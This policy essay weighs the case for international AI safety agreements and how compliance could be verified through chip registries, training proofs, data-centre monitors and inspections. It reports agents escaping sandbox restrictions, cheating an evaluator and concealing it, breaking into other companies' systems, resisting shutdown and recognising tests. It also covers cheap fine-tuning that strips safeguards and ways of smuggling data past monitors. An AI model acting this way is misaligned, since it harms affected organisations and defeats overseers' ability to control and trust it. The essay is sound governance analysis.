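Besides the four premises, the conclusion requires that an agreement be achievable and do more good than harm. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, wants limits on autonomous systems but thinks rivalry has made a halt unachievable, so he could accept all four premises and still reject the strictest version of the conclusion.

Almost no government denies that capabilities are growing quickly. Michael Kratsios denied only that rapid progress was a reason to pause, as 尚 and 谭 reported from the Security Council in September 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, roughly a threefold to eightfold increase each year.

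The claim that control lags behind has more opponents. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks the fears are overblown, and the Trump administration thinks its own measures keep progress safe. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the claim because they see familiar failures of secure design and oversight, which companies have too little incentive to fix.

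The US administration objects most sharply to the premise that AI could cause irreversible harm, which Kratsios has dismissed as an "ideological fixation". Beijing takes the premise seriously enough to cover AI escaping human control in its official safety guidelines, but it has not concluded that anyone should stop developing AI.

Trump agrees that there is a race but denies that it makes the United States careless, since the government can punish a careless company. The companies' behaviour suggests that competition does affect them. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate a slowdown, his competitors Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported him. These executives would have less need to coordinate if they felt free to slow down alone.

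Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the race "is not a law of nature". He said that companies claiming they would slow down if they could are able to, but that nobody should count on them to do so.

### A version that needs no extinction

A weaker argument does not depend on the most disputed premise. AI failures in one country already harm people in another. The victims' government has little authority over the developer, and the developer's government has less reason to care about foreigners than about its own voters. So states should at least warn one another and agree on minimum precautions.

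Although nobody believes a plane crash could end humanity, states already accept common air safety standards and let ICAO audit how well they apply them.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave another reason unrelated to extinction. No single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web summary of a brief the panel published in September 2026. If an agent in California and another in Hangzhou find the same way round a safeguard, each developer may treat its own case as a fluke.

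In a middle version of the argument, AI helps someone start a pandemic that kills millions but not everyone. This version supports stricter controls than the weak argument does, because governments accept stricter controls on pathogens and nuclear material than on aircraft. The table applies the weak argument to each level of coordination.

| Step | Is harm across borders enough to justify it? |
|---|---|
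| 1. Shared science | Yes. It costs little, and most countries cannot assess frontier models alone |
| 2. Incident reporting | Yes. This is where the weak argument is most convincing |
| 3. Common tests | Yes, as long as testers keep dangerous details private |
| 4. Binding standards | Usually, if they cost less than the harm they prevent |
| 5. Inspection | Audits of national regulators, yes. Foreign officials inside data centres probably need a risk of mass death |
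| 6. Limits on development | Suspending one faulty model, yes. A general halt needs a risk of extinction or something close to it |

A rough calculation shows why the case for a general halt depends so much on the stronger argument. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is 1%, the expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today are 80 million, and it could be reasonable to give up a great deal of medical progress to avoid them. If the chance is one in a million, the expected deaths are 8,000, roughly the number of people who die on the world's roads in two or three days. Two people who disagree only about this probability could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a halt, though that would give them no reason to disagree about incident reports.

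The Call for Control asks for mandatory tests, common standards and shared reporting, which the weaker argument is mostly enough to justify. The draft treaty to halt superintelligence depends on the stronger argument, about extinction.

Even if Kratsios is right to dismiss existential risk, an Australian official still has the same reason to want to hear about the next break-in within days. To refuse that request, Washington has to rely on its other arguments, about sovereignty and growth. In practice, it has already partly accepted the need to share such information by agreeing to an incident channel with China.

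### How leaders describe the danger

The Center on International Cooperation reports that speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Their concerns about it varied.

António Guterres used some of the gravest language when, days before the session, he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". He may mean "existential" more loosely than researchers do, since inequality is unlikely to cause human extinction. His warning that week about "killer robots" concerned weapons, a separate problem from a company losing control of a model. In July he had told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

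Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also warned of an "existential threat to humanity" (The New Indian Express, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, 2026). A week later he wrote to governments and developers that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026).

Trump told the same General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI and not "rein it in". He focused on the dangers of foreign control and lost growth. Xi Jinping's position is less clear. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and that China should keep it safe, reliable and controllable. His wording suggests that he sees the risks as serious but manageable by a competent state.

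Andy Burnham and Balakrishnan both describe the danger in terms of control. Burnham wants people to "always retain control", and Balakrishnan compared safeguards to the brakes on a car. Both ask more of developers than Trump does, and neither relies on a forecast of extinction to make this point. This is probably sensible diplomacy, because ministers who doubt that AI could kill everyone can still agree that people should be able to switch it off.

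### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The UN Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, during Britain's presidency, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In September 2025, the Council heard a list of risks that included loss of human control, according to the United Nations. A year later, France held the presidency and called the first meeting devoted to the safety of frontier AI.

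France had to explain why AI was a matter for the Council, which deals with threats to international peace. It argued that AI makes it easier to get dual-use expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, meaning knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. This argument is about misuse, which fits the Council's mandate more easily than loss of control does because diplomats have decades of practice with weapons in the wrong hands.

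Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, also raised the other danger. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age. He wanted capabilities to advance no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks.

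The heads of three AI companies spoke: Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told the Council. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he also said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful technology.

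Altman also proposed that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it with human intent, monitor it and keep it safe, Xinhua reported. Applied strictly, this standard might stop the next generation of models, because the UN panel had found in July that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. Altman's more modest practical requests were for common ways to measure capabilities, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments and the operators of power grids and similar services could warn one another.

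Amodei said the two main risks were misuse, for example to make biological weapons, and loss of control if AI becomes more capable than its developers can manage. He told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This is a sensible first step because most states have already renounced those weapons by treaty and would give up nothing new.

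Bengio asked for more than either executive did. He wanted developers to convince independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to release, and wanted governments to require licences and liability insurance, as they do in other dangerous industries. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were admitting that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and added that "they are right". Kratsios and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, kept to their governments' opposing positions on new global institutions.

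### What happened in the summer of 2026

The speakers had in mind a recent case involving AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a human directing the individual steps.

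On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an unusually automated attack, which it had reported to the police before it knew where the attack came from. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack five days later. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the immediate consequences were limited, though similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

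OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and it described the episode as the most severe of its kind it had found. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered it.

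The problem also involved several companies. Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged during the summer that some of their models had entered outside systems during tests, and an OpenAI agent had got into the Australian health database in June.

These incidents are good evidence for the weaker argument. Agents crossed from one organisation into another, and in Australia's case across a border, and the victims found out late. The incidents provide much less evidence about catastrophe, because people stopped the agents and nobody has shown that the agents could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down.

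### What the scientific assessments support

The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists three conditions that together could produce a loss of control: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, is able to pursue it, and operates somewhere that lets it do so. Bengio said that all three had come together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory.

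The panel's immediate lesson from the case was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. If that were the only problem, a competent security team could prevent a repeat. The panel's more serious concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. In that case, better security would help only until agents became good enough at planning around it.

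The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as reassuring. It reported that some experts find human extinction plausible and others dismiss it as highly unlikely.

Its first report, from July 2026, says that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. It also says there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions. That last finding is weaker than it sounds, since human employees come with no such guarantees either. The finding about tests is more troubling, because the Call's supporters mainly want common testing, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass in every country.

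The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Bengio leads, was more reassuring about existing systems. It concluded that they lacked the capabilities for a catastrophic loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Its experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control would be in future. The United States withheld its support from this edition. The report predates the summer's incidents, so its judgement about existing systems may already be out of date.

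### The charge of apocalyptic talk

Some of the panel's members dislike the way people talk about extinction. On 21 September 2026, the day the panel released its brief, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She was answering a question about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of everything or as something that "doesn't really matter", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

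Ressa's complaint is fair, and it also counts against people who dismiss the danger. Neither she nor Barral said the risk was small. Barral works for a company that would bear the cost of stricter rules, which is a reason to treat her view with some caution, but not to ignore it. At the same event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and accepted that experts disagree about the extrapolation. Loss of control over a very capable system is still an extrapolation.

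Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from harms that people suffer now. The panel's July report describes several, including AI-generated sexual abuse material and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' false beliefs. Ministers have limited time, and a summit about superintelligence probably leaves less of it for deepfakes. But many remedies overlap. A duty to report serious incidents could cover a chatbot that encouraged a suicide as well as an agent that broke into a database. A global halt would help victims of present harms much less, because the models that cause them would stay in use.

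The objection that existential risk is speculative is a strong one against measures that require large sacrifices. If nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can show that a halt would do more good than harm. The panel replies that governments face what it calls an evidence dilemma, because they need evidence to act but may be too late by the time they have it. This is a good argument for modest precautions and for collecting evidence faster. It doesn't justify a permanent ban by itself, since people could say the same about almost any imaginable disaster.

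### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Tucker and colleagues argue that the agents in the Hugging Face case did what OpenAI had built them to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. In their view, calling this "loss of control" presents corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and advertises how powerful the product is. They also warn against reading the agents' written notes as a record of motives, since a language model produces whatever text is plausible in context.

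*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) had made a related criticism of the panel's July report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) raises the practical concern that words like "rogue" will help OpenAI defend itself. It lists inquiries into the incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. These inquiries are all American and rely on existing law, which gives some support to Kratsios's view that national governments can deal with AI companies.

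Bengio told the Security Council that he understood why people suspected "a marketing stunt", but that many independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He has a point, since the account does not rest only on OpenAI's word. Hugging Face, which had no reason to promote OpenAI's product, described the attack before OpenAI admitted to it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also drew on an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The caution about agents' notes is also sound, but it does not change the fact that an agent broke into another company's servers, whether or not it had anything like a motive.

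Bad management and poor control of AI can occur together. If companies skip precautions they know about, that supports the premise that competition makes people careless. Tucker and colleagues would answer that liability is enough to correct this. Liability might be enough for a data breach in San Francisco, but a foreign victim would have to sue across borders. The panel also doubted whether one company could cover the largest losses, and compensation could not reverse deaths in a pandemic.

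### What would change minds

The American investigations could settle part of this argument. If investigators find that ordinary security measures would have contained OpenAI's agents, the case for treating the incident as negligence will be much stronger. If the agents would have got past even a well-built test environment, liability will look less adequate, because a company could take reasonable care and still lose control.

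The Trump administration would probably need evidence of danger to the United States itself to be persuaded that an international body is necessary. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory seriously attacked American hospitals, the administration would find it hard to reject such a body on grounds of sovereignty, since no American law would have applied to the laboratory. Repeated escapes by AI agents at companies that had met the administration's own minimum standards would also be evidence, because they would undermine its claim that national measures are enough.

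People who fear extinction should worry less if an independent review found that a much more capable model was safe because its safeguards worked, though they would want evidence that the model had not recognised the test. A clear slowdown in capabilities should also reassure them, because it would give control methods time to catch up. Advocates of a halt might still ask whether the same safeguards would hold for superintelligence, which nobody can test without building something close to it.

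A few years without a reported incident would reassure people only if they knew that companies were disclosing their failures. For example, Australia's records would have shown no sign of the June break-in for about three months.

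## Whether compliance could be checked

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a government may refuse to limit its own AI companies if it has only a rival's word that the rival is doing the same. Some rules are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a test report, but checking a cap on training compute requires knowing how thousands of machines in someone else's data center have been used.

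### What an inspector would need to know

An inspector would mainly want to know who has the chips, what the chips are running, how capable the resulting model is, and whether anyone has copied or released it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the AI work a state declares and detecting any work it leaves out. For declared work, the inspector confirms that the company trained the model as it claims and that the model passes the required tests. For undeclared work, the inspector accounts for all the time that chips in known data centres were running, then looks for undeclared data centres. This second task is harder because no single piece of evidence can prove that a secret site doesn't exist.

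Monitoring would also have to extend beyond the best-known companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips into four levels of readiness: deployable now, needing only engineering, needing research, and speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they may understate intelligence agencies' progress.

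### Finding and counting the chips

Belfield proposes a chip registry that would give every advanced chip a unique identity and record each change of owner, from the factory to the scrapyard. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors could check a random sample, because anyone using diverted chips for a frontier model would need thousands of them.

Ansari thinks a registry requires only engineering work, and that governments can already use customs data to spot suspicious shipments. Compliance is also easier to check because the chip industry is so concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use, and TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors. In the worst case, governments could halt production at a handful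 of factories.

A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At 2025 prices, that is perhaps 5,000 chips.

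A registry started today would also be missing some existing chips. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, though about a million might remain unaccounted for. Since old chips soon lose their value, the missing chips would matter most in an agreement's first few years.

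To find hidden chips, inspectors would look for signs of the chips' power use and heat output. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large water-cooled plant, which looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but none below. This was a single public study with few small sites, and spy agencies may do better. But the study assumed that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with deliberate concealment, even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out.

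### Watching what the chips do

Inspecting a data centre requires no new technology. Inspectors could count the racks, compare serial numbers with the registry and look for signs of tampering. But they couldn't tell from a visit whether a chip had been used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Visits also take a lot of staff, so they can't provide continuous monitoring.

Power meters help a little, because a big training run uses a lot of electricity steadily for weeks, but a climate simulation does too. Software that also analyzes network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but in settings where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator who does.

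A meter inside the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could probably alter the readings. Stronger designs put a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors all data entering and leaving the AI chip and erases its secret keys if someone breaks in. Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough data centres have the new chips. If work began now, the meters would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034.

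In cryptographic proof of training, a developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training and records which data it used in between. For each copy, it gives the inspector a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all but doesn't reveal what the file contains. Later the inspector picks a stretch of the run at random, has a trusted computer repeat it, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. A developer who lied about the training would have to invent a false record that still produced matching results when repeated.

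A proof of training covers only the training that the developer declared, so the inspector would also have to add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. If a data centre could perform 10^25 operations in a month and its owner accounts for 6 × 10^24, the owner has to explain the other 40%. Ansari places proof of training among the methods that still need research, since nobody has shown that the existing protocols are secure.

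Even with a perfect record, people could still disagree about what counts as forbidden work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let a company relabel its most important projects. That is sensible for a rule meant to slow companies down, but it would also limit some useful safety work.

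### Testing the model and asking the people

Once inspectors know which model a company trained, they can test it, as the safety institutes already do. Under an international agreement, they would also have to show that the model they tested is the one the company uses. They could do this by comparing hashes of the models' parameters. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected area inside the chip, might also make it possible to prove that a model got a certain score on a test without letting anyone see the model. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that these environments did not yet work across the many AI chips that a frontier model requires.

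AI companies have also discussed measuring capability during training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss is a single number that inspectors could compare across companies. However, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

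No measurement establishes whether a model is safe. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and it is harder when a model can detect that it is being tested.

Anyone can tell when a company has published a model, because anyone can download it. Theft is harder to detect because the original stays where it was. The best evidence would be an unexplained large transfer of data out of the building, since the largest models take up terabytes.

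Insiders can fill some of these gaps, because a secret project needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews simple enough to start now. How well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal or frightened those people are. An engineer in a state-run laboratory may say nothing if talking could lead to prison and their family lives nearby.

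Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the suspected country's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classes such methods as unilateral, separate from those that need that consent and those that need rules about hardware. But other countries can't easily check evidence gathered this way. For example, if the United States announced that its spies had found a secret data centre in China, Brazil would have to decide whether to believe it.

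The table gives Ansari's ratings for hardware methods. For the methods that rely on people, it draws on Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns new chips | Needs engineering; customs data usable now | Chips sold before it starts |
| Location checks by timed reply | Where a chip is | Needs engineering | Chips that are switched off or not equipped to reply |
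| Power monitoring | Whether a large site is running | Usable now, roughly | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Inspection visits | How many chips a site has, and whether anyone has tampered with them | Usable now | No continuous view of the work |
| On-chip metering | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research | No prototype; years to replace old chips |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run happened as described | Needs research | Covers only declared runs |
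| Protected model tests | Whether a given model got a given score | Needs research | Tests may miss the danger |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Undeclared work of any kind | Usable now | Loyalty, fear and lies |
| National intelligence | Undeclared work of any kind | Usable now | Others can't check the evidence |

The methods inspectors can use now would catch a careless cheat with a large data centre. The methods that would reveal exactly what the chips are computing are the least mature, but Ansari argues that a treaty would need them most.

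### The objection that software is intangible

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" say that the comparison fails because AI is software. Uranium is heavy and radioactive, and moving a kilogram of it to another country removes it from the first. A model is a file that someone can copy onto a few hard drives and carry across a border, leaving the original untouched.

Belfield accepts this about the finished model but not about how companies make one. Training at the frontier takes huge buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that very few companies can produce. On the trends of 2024, the largest run in 2030 would use about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people and 500 times the level that satellites can usually detect. Belfield adds that the supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each type of equipment on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers,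 while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

Monitoring large data centres is a good way to check the first company to build a dangerous model, which will probably need an enormous one, but it would work poorly for later developers, who may need less computing power.

A new user can modify an open-weight model without repeating the expensive original training. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. No satellite or chip registry could detect fine-tuning on that scale. Inspectors can affect an open-weight model only before its release, so a rule that relies on them has to apply during training or straight afterwards.

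Distributed training also weakens Belfield's reply, because the chips no longer have to be in one place. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. The machines in one such project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, so their traffic didn't look much like a normal training run. A developer could also split a job among cloud companies. For example, a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations could look like 58 separate jobs of 10^22, each too small to report.

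Cloud companies could catch some of this by sharing customer records, much as banks look for people who split up cash deposits to avoid notice. A registry also counts chips wherever they are, so it would still record the purchase of chips that were spread out to hide a project. A model with 10 billion parameters is far below the frontier, and Ansari reports that it remains unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier. Algorithms have already improved significantly, however, and Belfield concedes that significant improvements in either algorithms or distributed training would make his proposals much less attractive.

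### How better algorithms overtake a threshold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. The draft treaty to halt superintelligence assumes a threefold gain. The table shows what happens if a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, the sixfold rate continues, and each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second.

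| When | Operations needed | A site that could do it | Time needed | What the site looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10,000 H100s | About four months | A large cooling plant that satellites can usually find |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,000 H100s | About a month | A building with cooling like a supermarket's |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 100 H100s | Under two months | A shipping container |

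After three years, everyone might still be obeying a treaty that banned training above 10^26 operations, but the treaty would no longer prevent anyone from building a dangerous model.

The estimate is an average, and the compute needed for some capabilities may fall more slowly. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the requirement would still fall to 4.6 × 10^23 in nearly five years, though the delay would be useful.

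A starting threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule with that threshold would have missed most of that year's models from one of the three leading companies, though the strongest models may have used more.

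Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

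Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would help only briefly. If training became six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in about 15 months. Governments could write a falling threshold into an agreement, but each cut would bring in more developers and smaller sites. Even with a fixed threshold, regulators would have more models to check each year, according to Epoch AI.

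A compute threshold is useful for deciding whom to inspect first, but it can't be the only test of whether a model is dangerous. McCandlish wants regulators to consider the size of a single training run, what a model can do, and how much AI is speeding up research. The last two are harder to measure from outside, so an inspector would need more access to the company.

The disclosure also shows how little outsiders can currently verify. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Nobody outside the company could correct those estimates until it chose to publish its figures, and most of its competitors still keep theirs secret.

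### Inspection and secrecy

More access also gives inspectors more chances to learn a company's secrets. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

Even a willing company can limit what an evaluator it trusts is able to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR extensive access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that evidence had been removed and to describe it in general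 terms.

Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing a faster way to build AI would defeat the purpose of a safety review. But readers still have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them. The American public might accept that from an American non-profit, but the Chinese government probably wouldn't, and it would be just as reluctant to give METR the same access to a laboratory in Hangzhou.

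Engineers are therefore trying to design checks that reveal almost nothing except whether a state is keeping the rules. The simplest checks limit what inspectors may see. Belfield suggests letting them examine only a few randomly chosen racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Another proposal is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A slow reply suggests that the chip is doing work its owner hasn't declared, but reveals nothing about that work.

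*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious device. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, hash the traffic and send the inspector only the hashes. The inspector could later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to take the original data to a secure facility, where computers would repeat the work and report whether the results matched. Checking 3,200 random records would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand.

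With this design, neither side has to trust the other's electronics. That matters because China would have good reason to distrust a monitoring processor inside an American chip, and the United States would feel the same about a Chinese one. A simple glass splitter in the fibre gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the operator can see that only hashes are leaving. Both sides contribute to the random numbers the device uses, which prevents either from hiding messages in them.

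An operator could still get data past the device by hiding it in tiny variations in a chatbot's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip cluster this way in under three days. The remedy is to make the chips give exactly the same answer every time they repeat a calculation, so that any variation looks suspicious. Some developers can already do this under controlled conditions. The device also wouldn't stop a secret computation inside the building. It would only make it hard to send the results out through the cables, so guards would still have to look for hidden radios and people carrying hard drives.

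Perfect secrecy and perfect verification conflict, so Ansari suggests a more modest standard, in which a state may be able to tamper with its chips but not without leaving evidence. This seems achievable for the largest sites. A laboratory could take apart and alter one chip, but altering 10,000 unnoticed would be very difficult. A flaw planted at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

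### Trials that would settle the question

Much of this disagreement is about whether equipment would work, and building it would test that. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months. The demonstration could use as little as one AI server, one monitoring device and one computer to check the results.

A small demonstration wouldn't show that the method works in a busy commercial data centre whose owner wants to cheat. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a better test. An operator would let engineers install monitoring equipment on a cluster with real customers, then make a specific claim, such as that the cluster only ran finished models and trained nothing. An independent team would try to break the system without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the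 organisers would publish the results even if the equipment failed. Because Lucid sells verification technology, the results would be of little use without the team's independence and the promise to publish failures.

A test of AI verification would be most persuasive to governments if American and Chinese engineers took part on both sides. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* draws on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In an AI version, each country could install its own monitors at a data centre in the other, then try to train a forbidden model at home without the other side noticing. Each side would also try to steal secrets through the monitors, because a system that catches cheats but leaks trade secrets would fail politically.

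Such a trial would test only the sites that a country declares. To test whether hidden sites can be found, a government could put 1,000 chips in an ordinary warehouse and challenge foreign analysts to find them within six months. If they succeeded, a fairly low compute threshold would look enforceable. If they kept failing, inspectors would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory, and governments would have a strong reason to start the registry before companies sell several million more.

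## Whether the United States and China would take part

Even reliable inspections would achieve little if the countries with most of the chips refused to admit inspectors. The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States accounts for about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for about 15%.

If every country except the United States and China agreed to limit training, the limit would apply to a tenth of that computing power. Adding the United States would raise the figure to 85%, but China's share is large enough to train a frontier model. A training run that would take all the American machines one month would take the Chinese machines five months. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, as one estimate suggests, efficiency gains would make up for a fivefold shortage of computing power in only about eleven months.

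By the same calculation, all other countries combined, with 10% to the American share's seven and a half times as much, are about thirteen months behind at that rate. The real delay would be longer because no single country could use all of that 10%, but a deal between the United States and China would still need more members within a few years.

### Racing and restraint as a game

A simple game shows why two governments might both race even if both would be better off holding back. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, and the numbers are invented.

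| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

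Now suppose that any racing, by one side or both, brings a probability p of a disaster that costs each side 10. Every cell except the top left loses 10p:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | −10p, 4 − 10p |
| United States races | 4 − 10p, −10p | 1 − 10p, 1 − 10p |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 4 − 10p by racing, so restraint is better when p is above 0.1. If China races, the disaster may happen whatever the United States does, and racing is still better by 1. When p is above 0.1, there are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both sides show restraint and one in which both race, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

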